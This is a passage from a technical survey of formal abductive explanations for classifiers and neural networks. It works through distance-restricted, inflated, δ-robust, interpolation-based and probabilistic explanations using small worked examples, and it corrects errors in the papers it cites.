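The search can repair an explanation from another method by keeping its words and adding the fewest others needed to make it hold throughout the box. La Malfa and colleagues tested explanations from Anchors, which had an estimated precision of 0.996 on film reviews and 0.975 on tweets for one type of network. Only 12.5 per cent of the explanations for film reviews and 7.5 per cent of those for tweets held throughout the boxes, even though the boxes were small compared with the range of texts that Anchors samples.

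### VeriX and the output tolerance

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, applied bounded changes to images and to networks that predict a number. Let f(x) be the network's output. Their condition on X is that every x within distance ε of v that agrees with v on X satisfies

|f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ.

For classification, f returns the class and δ is 0, which gives the definition of Huang and Marques-Silva. For a numerical prediction, δ is the largest change in output that the user is willing to ignore.

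For example, let f(x) = 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ and v = (1, 1, 1), so that f(v) = 2. Let the output tolerance δ be 1, and let each free feature change by up to 0.5. If we fix only feature 1, the output stays between 1 and 3, which is within δ of f(v). If feature 1 is free, it alone can move the output by 2, which exceeds δ. The only AXp is therefore {1}. Wu and colleagues used the tolerance for a network that estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line.

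| Notion | Limit on the free features | What must stay the same | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-restricted AXp | One lₚ ball for all of them | Class | No superfluous feature |
| Optimal robust explanation | A separate set for each word | Class | Lowest total cost |
| VeriX explanation | One lₚ ball for all of them | Output, to within δ | No superfluous feature |

Wu and colleagues also call their explanations optimal robust explanations. They explain that their optimum is local, meaning that no feature is superfluous, although they first say that they compute the smallest number of features. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) keeps the definition under the name "optimal verified explanation" and calls a smallest one a global optimum. The nearest-neighbour boxes are continuous, as the point (0.2, 0.3) shows, but Wu and colleagues describe them as discrete,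 as if they contained only the k words.

A more substantial difference is that all free features share one limit in a single ball, while each has its own limit when the sets are separate. If 25 free words each move an l₂ distance of ε, the whole text moves by 5ε. An explanation that holds for separate l₂ balls of radius ε therefore also holds for a single ball of radius ε, but the converse can fail. Under l∞ the two conditions are equivalent.

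### The critical radius of a set of features

For a given set X of fixed features, we can ask how large ε can be while X remains a weak AXp. The critical radius r(X) is the infimum of the distances from v to counterexamples that agree with v on X, or infinity if there are none. X is a weak AXp for every ε below r(X) and for no ε above it. At ε = r(X), X is a weak AXp only if no such counterexample lies at exactly that distance.

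Fixing more features never lowers the critical radius, because it can only rule out counterexamples. X is an AXp when it is a weak AXp but stops being one if we free any of its features. This holds on a single, possibly empty range of ε, which starts at the largest critical radius among the sets formed by removing one feature from X and ends at r(X). If X stops being an AXp as ε grows, it therefore never becomes one again.

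Earlier work on robustness studies closely related quantities. The critical radius of the empty set is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) calls the maximum safe radius. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) looks for a set of at most K features to fix that maximizes the distance to the nearest adversarial example that changes only the other features. Its method is greedy, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best set. A smallest AXp solves the reverse problem, in which the distance is given and the number of fixed features is minimized.

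A verifier can locate a critical radius by binary search, as *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) notes for the nearest adversarial example. The search moves to a larger radius if the verifier proves that no counterexample exists at the current one, and to a smaller radius if the verifier finds a counterexample. Each step halves the interval that contains r(X).

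### A classifier with three features

Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate their definition with a classifier whose three features can take any real value:

κ(x) = 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and κ(x) = 0 otherwise.

The instance v = (1, 1, 1) has class 1. Over 𝔽, a large enough change to any one feature changes the class, so the only AXp is {1, 2, 3}.

To find the critical radii, let s(x) = 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃, which equals 2 at v. The class changes when s becomes negative or when x₁ leaves the interval between 0 and 2. Under l∞, each free feature can change by up to ε independently of the others. The quickest way to make s negative is to lower x₁ and raise x₂ and x₃ together. Changing each by t reduces s by 4t, t and t respectively. With all three features free, s falls by 6t and becomes negative once t exceeds 2/6 = 1/3.

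The same calculation, 2 divided by the total weight of the free features, works for the other sets. Feature 1 has weight 4, and the other two features each have weight 1. The limits on x₁ never matter, because x₁ must change by 1 to reach them, and a change of just over 1/2 already makes s negative.

| Fixed features | Free weights | Critical radius under l∞ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 1 | 2/6 = 1/3 |
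| {2} or {3} | 4, 1 | 2/5 |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| {1} | 1, 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 1 | 2/1 = 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | None | Infinite |

At a set's critical radius, s can fall to 0 but no lower, so the class is still 1. Each set is therefore a weak AXp up to and including its critical radius, which gives the following explanations.

| ε | AXps | Number of AXps | Number of weak AXps |
|---|---|---|---|
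| Up to 1/3 | ∅ | 1 | 8 |
| Above 1/3, up to 2/5 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | 7 |
| Above 2/5, up to 1/2 | {1}, {2, 3} | 2 | 5 |
| Above 1/2, up to 1 | {1} | 1 | 4 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 2 | 3 |
| Above 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

When ε is just above 1/3, fixing any one feature is enough, so {1} and {2} are both explanations. However, {2} fails as soon as ε exceeds 2/5, while {1} holds until ε reaches 1. A list of the AXps at a single radius does not show this difference. From ε = 2 onwards, the only AXp is the unrestricted one, although no ball of finite radius contains all of 𝔽.

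The choice of cost function can change which robust explanation is optimal. In the row with {1} and {2, 3}, the optimal one is {1} if all features have equal costs. If feature 1 costs 3 and the others cost 1 each, it is {2, 3}, with a total cost of 2.

### Counting explanations as the radius grows

Weak AXps can only disappear as ε grows, and in this example their number falls from 8 to 1. The number of AXps, however, goes from 1 to 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1, which contradicts a remark by Huang and Marques-Silva that the number of distance-restricted AXps is non-decreasing in the distance. The result they then state formally is about weak CXps, and it is correct. A set is a weak CXp exactly when the features outside it are not a weak AXp, so the number of weak CXps in this example rises through 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7.

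The similar slip by Izza and colleagues, noted earlier, concerns weak AXps. They correctly add that no such rule holds for AXps or CXps.

The size of an explanation can mislead in a similar way. A smallest AXp never gets smaller as ε grows (here its size runs 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3), but an arbitrary AXp can shrink. Suppose the deletion procedure tries to remove feature 1 first. At ε = 0.45 it can remove feature 1, and it returns {2, 3}. At ε = 0.6 it has to keep feature 1 but can remove the other two, so it returns {1}. The larger ball gives the shorter explanation, and the two explanations share no features.

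### What the norm changes

Under l₁, the absolute changes to the free features must add up to at most ε. The score s decreases most when the whole change is made to the free feature with the largest weight, so the critical radius is 2 divided by that weight. Under l₂, the squared changes must add up to at most ε², and the critical radius is 2 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared free weights.

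| Fixed features | l∞ | l₂ | l₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.5 |
| {2} or {3} | 0.4 | 0.485 | 0.5 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1} | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Under l₁, the AXp is ∅ up to ε = 1/2, then {1} up to ε = 2, and {1, 2, 3} beyond that. These three ranges have 8, 4 and 1 weak AXps, respectively. The result at ε = 1 matches the single AXp {1} that both papers report.

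The sets {2}, {3} and {2, 3} are never AXps under l₁. Fixing feature 2, feature 3 or both does not help while feature 1 is free, because the nearest counterexamples change only feature 1. Under l∞, all free features can change by the full radius at the same time, so fixing any one of them increases the distance to the nearest counterexample. Under l₂, a larger change in one feature leaves less room for changes in the others, but changing them together still reaches a counterexample at a smaller distance than changing one alone. The AXps appear in the same order as under l∞, but at different radii.

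For the same ε, the l∞ ball contains the l₂ ball, which contains the l₁ ball. An explanation that holds under l∞ therefore also holds under l₂ and l₁ at that radius, and each critical radius either stays the same or increases from l∞ to l₂ to l₁. When only one feature is free, all three distances are equal, and so are the critical radii.

The difference between the norms grows with the number of features. If all 784 pixels of an image change equally, ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1 under l∞, about 0.0036 under l₂ and about 0.00013 under l₁. An explanation is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is stated.

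### Units and categories

A distance also depends on the units of the features. Suppose that feature 1 in the example is a length in centimetres and we record it in millimetres instead. Its value in v becomes 10 and its weight in s becomes 0.4, but the classifier makes the same decision about every object. At ε = 3 under l∞, the only AXp in centimetres is {1, 2, 3}. In millimetres it is {2, 3}, because a change of 3 millimetres in feature 1 is too small to change the decision once the other two features are fixed. Unrestricted explanations do not have this problem because their definition does not use a distance.

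The usual remedy is to rescale the features to a common range. Huang and Marques-Silva did this for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with ε set to 0.05 and 0.1. Rescaling makes the radii comparable, but it leaves implicit a judgement about which changes are equally large. If one very high income stretches the income range, a step of 0.05 may cover most of the incomes in the data. Setting a separate limit for each feature, in that feature's units, makes the judgement explicit.

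Distance is harder to apply to categorical features. For example, suppose a classifier approves a loan if the applicant has a job (1 or 0) and an income of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The applicant v = (1, 0.8) has the unrestricted AXp {job, income}. Under l∞ with ε = 0.4, the income can fall to 0.4, but the job feature cannot change because its only other value is at distance 1. The restricted AXp is therefore {income}, even though losing the job would also lead to a refusal.

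If having a job is coded as 0 or 1 and income is scaled to [0, 1], no l∞ radius ε lets the job feature change while still restricting income. The job feature is fixed when ε is below 1, and every income is allowed when ε = 1. If the solver treats the job feature as continuous, it may return a counterexample in which that feature is 0.6, a value no applicant can have.

The encoding of categories also affects the distance between inputs. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 puts December and January 11 apart. With one-hot encoding, any change of month alters two binary features, which is a distance of 2 under l₁, about 1.41 under l₂ and 1 under l∞. The l₀ distance avoids most of these problems if each categorical variable counts as one feature, but it doesn't limit how much a numeric feature such as income can change.

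Combining restrictions can help. For example, a definition can let the job take either value, limit the income to a range around 0.8, and require exactly one month feature to be 1. Izza and colleagues allow for such a case by adding a constraint to the search for adversarial examples. Word embeddings also address this problem by turning a category with thousands of values into points, so that the distances between values have some meaning.

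### Choosing the radius

Huang and Marques-Silva suggest choosing ε according to the coverage the explanation should have or the degree of robustness the user wants. Neither criterion determines a value on its own, and the choice has a large effect. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues report that every pixel is free when ε is 1 per cent of the brightness range, and that more pixels have to be fixed as ε rises to 5, 10 and 100 per cent. They regard the 1 per cent case as having no valid explanation and recommend a larger ε, but by the definition, the empty set is an AXp in that case.

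*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty for models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature. Explanations generally grew with ε, and at ε = 0.01 two credit datasets had too few non-trivial explanations for a proper average. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* tests a related type of model that predicts heart disease. Its method fixed an average of 29.1 per cent of the features within a small ball (ε = 0.1), and 61.2 per cent when each continuous feature could vary over its full range in the training data.

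For text, the useful range of ε can be narrow. La Malfa and colleagues found that at ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation of one ten-word film review was the entire review. Across their tests with ε-balls, they report explanation lengths of 5 ± 5 words at ε = 0.01, 5.5 ± 4.5 at 0.05 and 7.5 ± 2.5 at 0.1. These figures look like midpoints and half-ranges. If so, the explanations at 0.01 ranged from no words to ten, so the same radius was too small for some texts and too large for others.

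Wu and colleagues propose showing several radii at once by colouring each pixel according to the largest ε at which it is free. Such a map makes sense only if the explanation for each radius contains those for all smaller radii. Separate runs of the deletion procedure do not ensure this, as the example with {2, 3} and {1} showed. The explanations will be nested if one starts with the largest ε and then, for each smaller one, removes features only from the explanation already found. The procedure can start from that explanation because it is still a weak AXp in the smaller ball.

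Another option is to report the critical radius along with the explanation. For the three-feature classifier, a user who chose ε = 0.6 under l∞ would learn that fixing feature 1 is enough for any ε up to 1, but not for larger ε. Finding the critical radius takes a few more calls to the verifier, and it shows how much the explanation depends on the chosen ε.

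## Definitions that relax the fixed values or the certainty

Every definition so far fixes features at their exact values in v and allows no exceptions among the admissible inputs. Exact values make an explanation narrow. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* points out that an explanation fixing a patient's blood pressure at 140.0 may fail at 140.1, although the difference is smaller than the measurement error. Allowing no exceptions can make an explanation long, because a single unusual counterexample may require fixing many more features.

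### A network small enough to solve by hand

Kolárik and colleagues compare several definitions on a network with three inputs between 0 and 4. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = max(2x₁ + x₃, 0) and h₂ = max(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃, 0),

and the class is c₁ if h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and c₂ otherwise. For v = (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the class is c₁.

The whole network reduces to one inequality. Since the inputs are never negative, h₁ always equals 2x₁ + x₃. When h₂ is positive, the condition for c₁ is therefore 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), or

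6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂.

When h₂ is 0, the class is c₁, and the inequality also holds because x₂ is at most x₁ + x₃. The inequality therefore holds exactly when the class is c₁.

The survey's AXp for v is {1, 3}. When x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, the left side is 21 and the right side is at most 16. Neither feature is enough alone, because (1, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3) both have class c₂. At the second point, the left side is 15 and the right side is 16. The other two pairs of features are also AXps. The coverage of {1, 3} is a line segment on which only x₂ varies, so it has zero volume in the input space.

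### Inflated explanations

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2024), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace each fixed value by a set of values. An inflated explanation consists of an AXp X and, for each feature j in X, a set Eⱼ that contains vⱼ, such that

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for every j in X) → κ(x) = c.

Each Eⱼ must also be maximal, meaning that adding any further value to it, with the other sets unchanged, would admit a counterexample.

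One example of an inflated explanation uses a list of rules that assesses accident risk from a driver's age group and car colour. For a junior driver with a red car, the only AXp fixes both features, so it covers one of the 18 possible inputs. The inflated explanation is that the driver is junior or senior and the car is red, blue, green or black. It covers 8 inputs, and the classifier is still guaranteed to make the same decision for all of them.

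The method computes an AXp, then widens one feature at a time, using a solver to check after each step that the class is still certain. For a numerical feature, it moves each end of an interval in steps whose size the user chooses, so the result is maximal only up to that step size. In another example, a student gets a B with a quiz mark of 5 and a project mark of 7. The method widens these to 0–6.6 and 7–8.8, although the grade formula would allow any quiz mark below 6⅔ and any project mark of at least 7 and below 9.

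In the small network, the resulting intervals depend on which feature is widened first. Widening feature 1 first, with x₃ still fixed at 3, lets x₁ fall to 1/6 but leaves no room to lower x₃. Widening feature 3 first lets x₃ fall to 2, but x₁ must then stay at 1 or more. Kolárik and colleagues give the intervals 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x₃ ≤ 4, which are valid but not maximal.

An inflated explanation keeps the full guarantee of its original AXp because it covers every input that the AXp covers. Computing it requires additional solver calls, and the sets of allowed values for the features expanded last may barely grow.

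### Choosing the width in advance

*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* reverses the procedure. The user first chooses a width δᵢ for each feature, and the program then looks for a minimal set X such that

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (|xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c.

The paper calls the result a δ-robust AXp. This is the reverse of a distance-restricted explanation because the free features may take any value, while the "fixed" ones may move a little. The deletion procedure works as before, with one check per feature after an initial check that the class is certain when every feature stays within its width. If the initial check fails, no δ-robust AXp exists, although an ordinary AXp always does.

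For the small network with all widths equal to 0.5, the only δ-robust AXp is {2, 3}. The pair {1, 3} now fails because x₁ = 0.5 and x₃ = 2.5 reduce the left side of the inequality to 15.5. In the paper's example from a dataset of glass samples, a δ-robust AXp with widths of 0.09 covers 43 per cent of the volume of an inflated explanation with the same features. The inflated explanation fixes the potassium content to a single value, while the δ-robust one allows a range of values for every feature.

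The features of a δ-robust AXp form a weak AXp but need not be minimal, although the paper states that they form an ordinary AXp. Suppose the class is 1 when 10x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5, both features lie between 0 and 1, and v = (0.5, 1). Feature 1 alone is an AXp. With widths of 0.05, x₁ can drop to 0.45, so the δ-robust AXp needs feature 2 as well.

To explain a group of inputs with the same class, the paper averages them into a representative, sets each feature's width to δ times that feature's standard deviation in the group, and computes a δ-robust AXp for the representative. The resulting feature scores were closer to scores computed separately for every member than SHAP's or LIME's were, and they took far less time to compute than explaining each member.

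But the guarantee applies only to the region around the representative, which may leave out most of the group. If three patients have blood pressures of 130, 140 and 150, the standard deviation is about 8.2. With δ = 0.3, the value in one of the paper's examples, an explanation that includes blood pressure covers readings from about 137.6 to 142.4, which includes only the middle patient. Some member of a group always lies roughly a standard deviation or more from the mean, so a δ of 0.3 excludes at least one member whenever a feature in the explanation varies within the group. A guarantee for every member requires wider intervals, and then an explanation may not exist.

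### Any formula that implies the class

Intervals treat each feature separately. They cannot express that a low value of one feature is acceptable if another is high. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, drop this restriction. A space explanation of class c is any formula φ about the features such that

∀x ∈ 𝔽: φ(x) → κ(x) = c.

AXps, intervals and distance-restricted explanations are special cases. For the small network, the survey gives the formula x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. This is correct because it makes 6x₁ + 5x₃ at least 20, and 4x₂ never exceeds 16.

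| Explanation of v = (1, 1, 3) | Condition | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| AXp {1, 3} | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% |
| Survey's intervals | x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3 | 18.8% |
| Inflated, feature 1 first | x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3 | 24.0% |
| Inflated, feature 3 first | x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2 | 37.5% |
| Survey's formula | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50.0% |
| Weakest condition on features 1 and 3 | 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16 | 73.3% |
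| Entire class c₁ | 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | 91.1% |

A larger region does not always contain a smaller one. The survey's formula covers inputs with x₁ = 4 and x₃ = 0, which are outside every box in the table. But it excludes inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 2, which the larger inflated explanation covers.

The last row is also a space explanation, and for a real network the corresponding formula would be as complicated as the network itself. The definition therefore does not keep explanations simple. It also does not mention v, and as written it accepts even a contradictory formula, which covers no input. In practice, the method avoids that problem by starting from the statement x = v and weakening it.

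### How a proof yields a formula

The weakening uses Craig interpolation. Let A be the statement x = v, and let B combine the encoded network, the feature ranges and the claim that the class is not c. A and B contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that occur in both. Every input that satisfies I has class c because I contradicts B, so I is a space explanation. It also covers v, since it follows from A.

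A solver that has proved the contradiction can read an interpolant off the proof. For the small network, one such proof runs as follows.

1. From B, the class is not c₁, so 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 4x₂.
2. Also from B, x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ ≥ 0. Hence 5x₁ + 5x₃ < 16, which means x₁ + x₃ < 3.2.
3. From A, x₁ + x₃ = 1 + 3, so x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, which contradicts step 2.

Keeping what A contributed gives the survey's formula, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. Negating what B contributed gives the weaker formula x₁ + x₃ ≥ 3.2, which covers more inputs. Any threshold between 3.2 and 4 is also valid, and one of the algorithms that Labbaf and colleagues tested uses such a threshold. A different proof can give different formulas. If step 2 had not used x₁ ≥ 0, the two formulas would have been 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 21 and 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16.

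One proof is enough, whereas the deletion procedure needs a solver call for every feature. Labbaf and colleagues measured the difference on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features. The table gives averages per patient.

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
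| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

These more general formulas are harder to read. A doctor cannot take in a list of 51 inequalities over 13 features. Removing the superfluous ones reduced the average to 6.4 but took about 8 seconds per patient, and on larger networks this full reduction ran out of time. One interpolation algorithm produced formulas with an average of 67,331 terms for images of digits. Labbaf and colleagues also found that their method's running time rose more steeply than VeriX's with the number of layers, but much less steeply with the number of inputs. They describe the resulting explanations as more meaningful than earlier ones, but their measurements show only that the formulas are more general. They did not test whether people understand them better.

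### Replacing certainty with a probability

The definitions above still exclude every counterexample. A probabilistic explanation tolerates some. Choose a distribution over the inputs and a threshold δ, which is now a probability and not a width. A set X is a weak probabilistic AXp if

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ≥ δ.

The bar means "given that", so the formula concerns a random input that agrees with v on the fixed features. Most of the literature assumes independent features whose values are all equally likely. The probability is then the fraction of matching inputs that have class c.

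*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a decision tree with three features for which {1, 3} is an AXp. Fixing only feature 3 preserves the class for 15 of the 16 matching inputs (93.75 per cent), so feature 3 alone is enough when δ = 0.93.

Allowing a small probability of error can shrink an explanation much further. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes-or-no features, one with weight 1,000 and the others with weight 1. The classifier returns class 1 when the total weight of the features equal to 1 is at least 1,250. For the all-ones input, every AXp contains the heavy feature and 250 of the others. The heavy feature alone preserves the class with a probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 features will be 1 in a random input, far more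 than the 250 needed.

That figure is not a guarantee for any particular input. If all the other features are 0, the class changes even though the heavy feature is still 1. The figure also depends on the distribution. If real inputs rarely have more than 200 of the light features, the same explanation is nearly always wrong. For continuous features, even δ = 1 is slightly weaker than "for all", since it allows counterexamples with total probability zero.

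### Why removing one feature at a time no longer works

Fixing more features never breaks an absolute guarantee that the class stays the same, but it can lower the probability that it does. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) show this in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* with a tree over three binary features. The tree returns class 0 when exactly two features are 1, and class 1 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which has class 1.

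| Number of features fixed at 1 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 |

Let δ = 5/8. The full set of features meets the threshold, but removing any one feature leaves a set that does not. With an absolute guarantee, this would prove that the full set is minimal. Here the full set is not minimal, because the empty set also meets the threshold. To certify minimality in general, a program has to consider all subsets, not only those with one feature fewer.

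Even in a linear model, fixing an additional feature can lower the probability that the class is preserved. In another example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, fixing feature 1 preserves the class with probability 1/2, and fixing feature 2 as well lowers this to 3/8, because the observed value of feature 2 counts against the class.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, require only local minimality: an explanation meets the threshold, but no longer does if any single feature is removed. A much smaller subset may still meet it. This seems to be rare in practice, as the paper cites earlier experiments in which 99.8 per cent of the approximate explanations computed for decision trees were truly minimal. For neural networks with binary weights, the paper's explanations were one third to two thirds shorter than AXps. Subercaseaux and colleagues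 prove that for linear models with independent yes-or-no features, every locally minimal explanation is minimal.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* presents a version of the deletion procedure that tries each feature once. Its result may not even be locally minimal, because a feature that has to stay at first may become removable later. This can happen when κ(x) = x₃ ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), v = (1, 1, 1) and δ = 3/4.

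1. Removing feature 1 leaves {2, 3}, with probability 1/2, so feature 1 stays.
2. Removing feature 2 leaves {1, 3}, with probability 1, so feature 2 goes.
3. Removing feature 3 leaves {1}, with probability 1/2, so feature 3 stays.

The procedure returns {1, 3}, yet {3} alone has probability 3/4. Repeating the passes until nothing more can go solves this problem.

The probability is monotone again if it is averaged over all inputs instead of computed for one. Bassan and colleagues define the value of a set X as the probability that two random inputs have the same class, given that they agree on X. Fixing another feature splits the matching inputs into groups, and the average agreement within the groups is never lower than the agreement before the split. In the three-feature example, the values for 0, 1, 2 and 3 fixed features are 17/32, 18/32, 20/32 and 1. The deletion procedure therefore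 finds a truly minimal set again, but this set shows which features matter to the classifier on average and no longer explains the decision about v.

### A tolerance in the threshold

Finding a smallest probabilistic explanation is hard even for simple models. Subercaseaux and colleagues noticed that a tiny change in the threshold δ can greatly change the size of the smallest explanation, and they argue that a user who asks for 95 per cent would hardly object to 94.9997 per cent. They therefore accept a smallest explanation for any threshold δ* within ε of δ.

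This makes the problem tractable for linear models with yes-or-no features whose values are all equally likely. The method ranks the features by how strongly their observed values support the class. For any k, the top k features are the best k to choose, as in Fernandes and Rocha's method for accepted inputs. To find k, the method draws δ* at random from the permitted range, then uses binary search to find the smallest k whose probability, estimated by sampling, reaches δ*. Drawing the threshold at random makes it unlikely to fall so close to a true probability that sampling cannot settle whether the threshold is reached.

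In the paper's five-feature example, the top 0, 1, 2 and 3 features achieve probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 7/8 and 1. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the answer has two features if δ* is at most 0.875 and three otherwise. The user can't control which of these answers the method returns, or be certain that it is right, because the method fails with a small probability γ. A user who needs a probability of at least δ can set the whole permitted range above δ. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of features, and also grows with 1/ε² and 1/γ². The paper acknowledges that the method already requires heavy computation for 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01.

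### Explanations in terms of a network's internal features

For images, a list of pixels may be the wrong kind of explanation, however short it is. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use a network's internal quantities as features instead. They study networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images, and compute the class from the similarity scores. An abductive latent explanation is a condition on these internal quantities that v meets and that guarantees the same class for every image that meets it.

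Such networks already provide explanations, usually the prototypes with the highest scores, but these may not be sufficient. In the paper's example, a network uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image 1 | Score in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
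| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal. The usual explanation would be that the royal beak has the highest score, 8. The same is true of image 2, which gets 137 points for emperor and 115 for royal.

Adding the second-highest score fixes the explanation. If the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and no other prototype scores more than 3, then royal gets at least 14 points more than emperor. The neck patch belongs in the explanation, even though it is evidence for an emperor penguin, because its score is the upper limit for all the remaining prototypes.

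Soria and colleagues compute such explanations without a solver, by using distances between prototypes to bound the scores that the explanation does not fix. The guarantee no longer refers to anything visible in the image, so one has to run the network and read its internal scores to find out whether an explanation applies to another picture. Soria and colleagues added names such as "royal beak" to make the example readable, but these names are human interpretations, and the proof covers only the scores.

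## What domain and distance restrictions each guarantee

Two explanations can list the same features with the same values and still have different guarantees, because a guarantee covers only the admissible inputs. The earlier classifier with three real-valued features illustrates this. It returns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, so the instance v = (1, 1, 1) has class 1.

### One explanation with two guarantees

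Suppose x₂ + x₃ = 2 in every feasible input. The condition 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃ then becomes x₁ ≥ 1/2, so only feature 1 can affect the class, and {1} is the only AXp over the feasible inputs. Without the constraint, {1} is also the only AXp within l∞ distance 1 of v. In both cases, fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees the predicted class, but the first guarantee covers the feasible inputs and the second covers the inputs within distance 1 of v.

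| Input | Class | x₂ + x₃ | Distance from v | Explanations that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Both |
| (1, 9, −7) | 1 | 2 | 8 | Domain-restricted only |
| (1, 1.9, 1.9) | 1 | 3.8 | 0.9 | Distance-restricted only |
| (1, 5, 5) | 0 | 10 | 4 | Neither |

The domain restriction allows x₂ and x₃ to change by any amount as long as their sum stays at 2. The distance restriction allows the sum to change, but neither feature may change by more than 1. The last input also has x₁ = 1 but its class is 0, so anyone told only that "x₁ = 1 was enough" would misclassify it.

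The unrestricted AXp, {1, 2, 3}, avoids the error because it matches only v. If the domain is instead a sample consisting of v and the four inputs in the table, the only counterexample is (1, 5, 5), which differs from v in features 2 and 3. The sample-based AXps are therefore {2} and {3}. Neither includes feature 1 because it equals 1 throughout the sample, but the unsampled input (0, 1, 1) has class 0 and refutes both explanations.

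Both guarantees can also hold for {1} at once. If a set of features suffices over the feasible inputs and over the ball, it suffices over every input in either set.

### Combining the restrictions

Definitions more commonly combine the restrictions the other way, admitting only inputs that are both feasible and close to v, as Izza and colleagues allow. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* builds this combination into its definition by placing the ball inside an input domain that may be smaller than the full product of feature ranges. The combined restriction gives a weaker guarantee than either restriction alone, so explanations can be shorter.

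In the example without the constraint, the empty set suffices up to ε = 1/3, because the nearest counterexamples lower x₁ and raise both x₂ and x₃. The constraint rules these out, since x₂ can rise only if x₃ falls by the same amount. The class can then change only if x₁ falls below 1/2, so the empty set suffices up to ε = 1/2. At ε = 0.4, for instance, the input (0.6, 1.4, 1.4) has class 0, so an unconstrained explanation must fix at least one feature. The constraint excludes this input because its last two features add up to 2.8.

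For every ε above 1/2, {1} is the only AXp under both restrictions. Without the constraint, an explanation must include a second feature once ε exceeds 1 and all three features once ε exceeds 2. A user who trusts the constraint and accepts {1} doesn't need a radius, because {1} holds for all feasible inputs at any distance.

### Coherence

Explanations of different decisions should not fit the same input, since the input would then appear to belong to two classes. Cooper and Amgoud call this requirement coherence. Let v and v′ be inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes, and let X and X′ be explanations of these decisions. X and X′ are coherent if no possible input agrees with v on X and with v′ on X′.

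Two weak AXps for different classes, defined over the same set R, cannot both match an input in R. If some x in R matched both X, which explains class c, and X′, which explains a different class c′, then κ(x) would have to equal both c and c′, but κ gives each input only one class. Setting R = 𝔽 proves coherence for unrestricted explanations, and setting R to the feasible inputs proves it for domain-restricted explanations that share the same constraints.

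Over 𝔽, two explanations of opposite decisions must fix at least one common feature at different values, because otherwise some input would match both. In the admissions example, work experience and good grades guarantee admission, so every explanation of a rejection must include either a lack of work experience or a lack of good grades.

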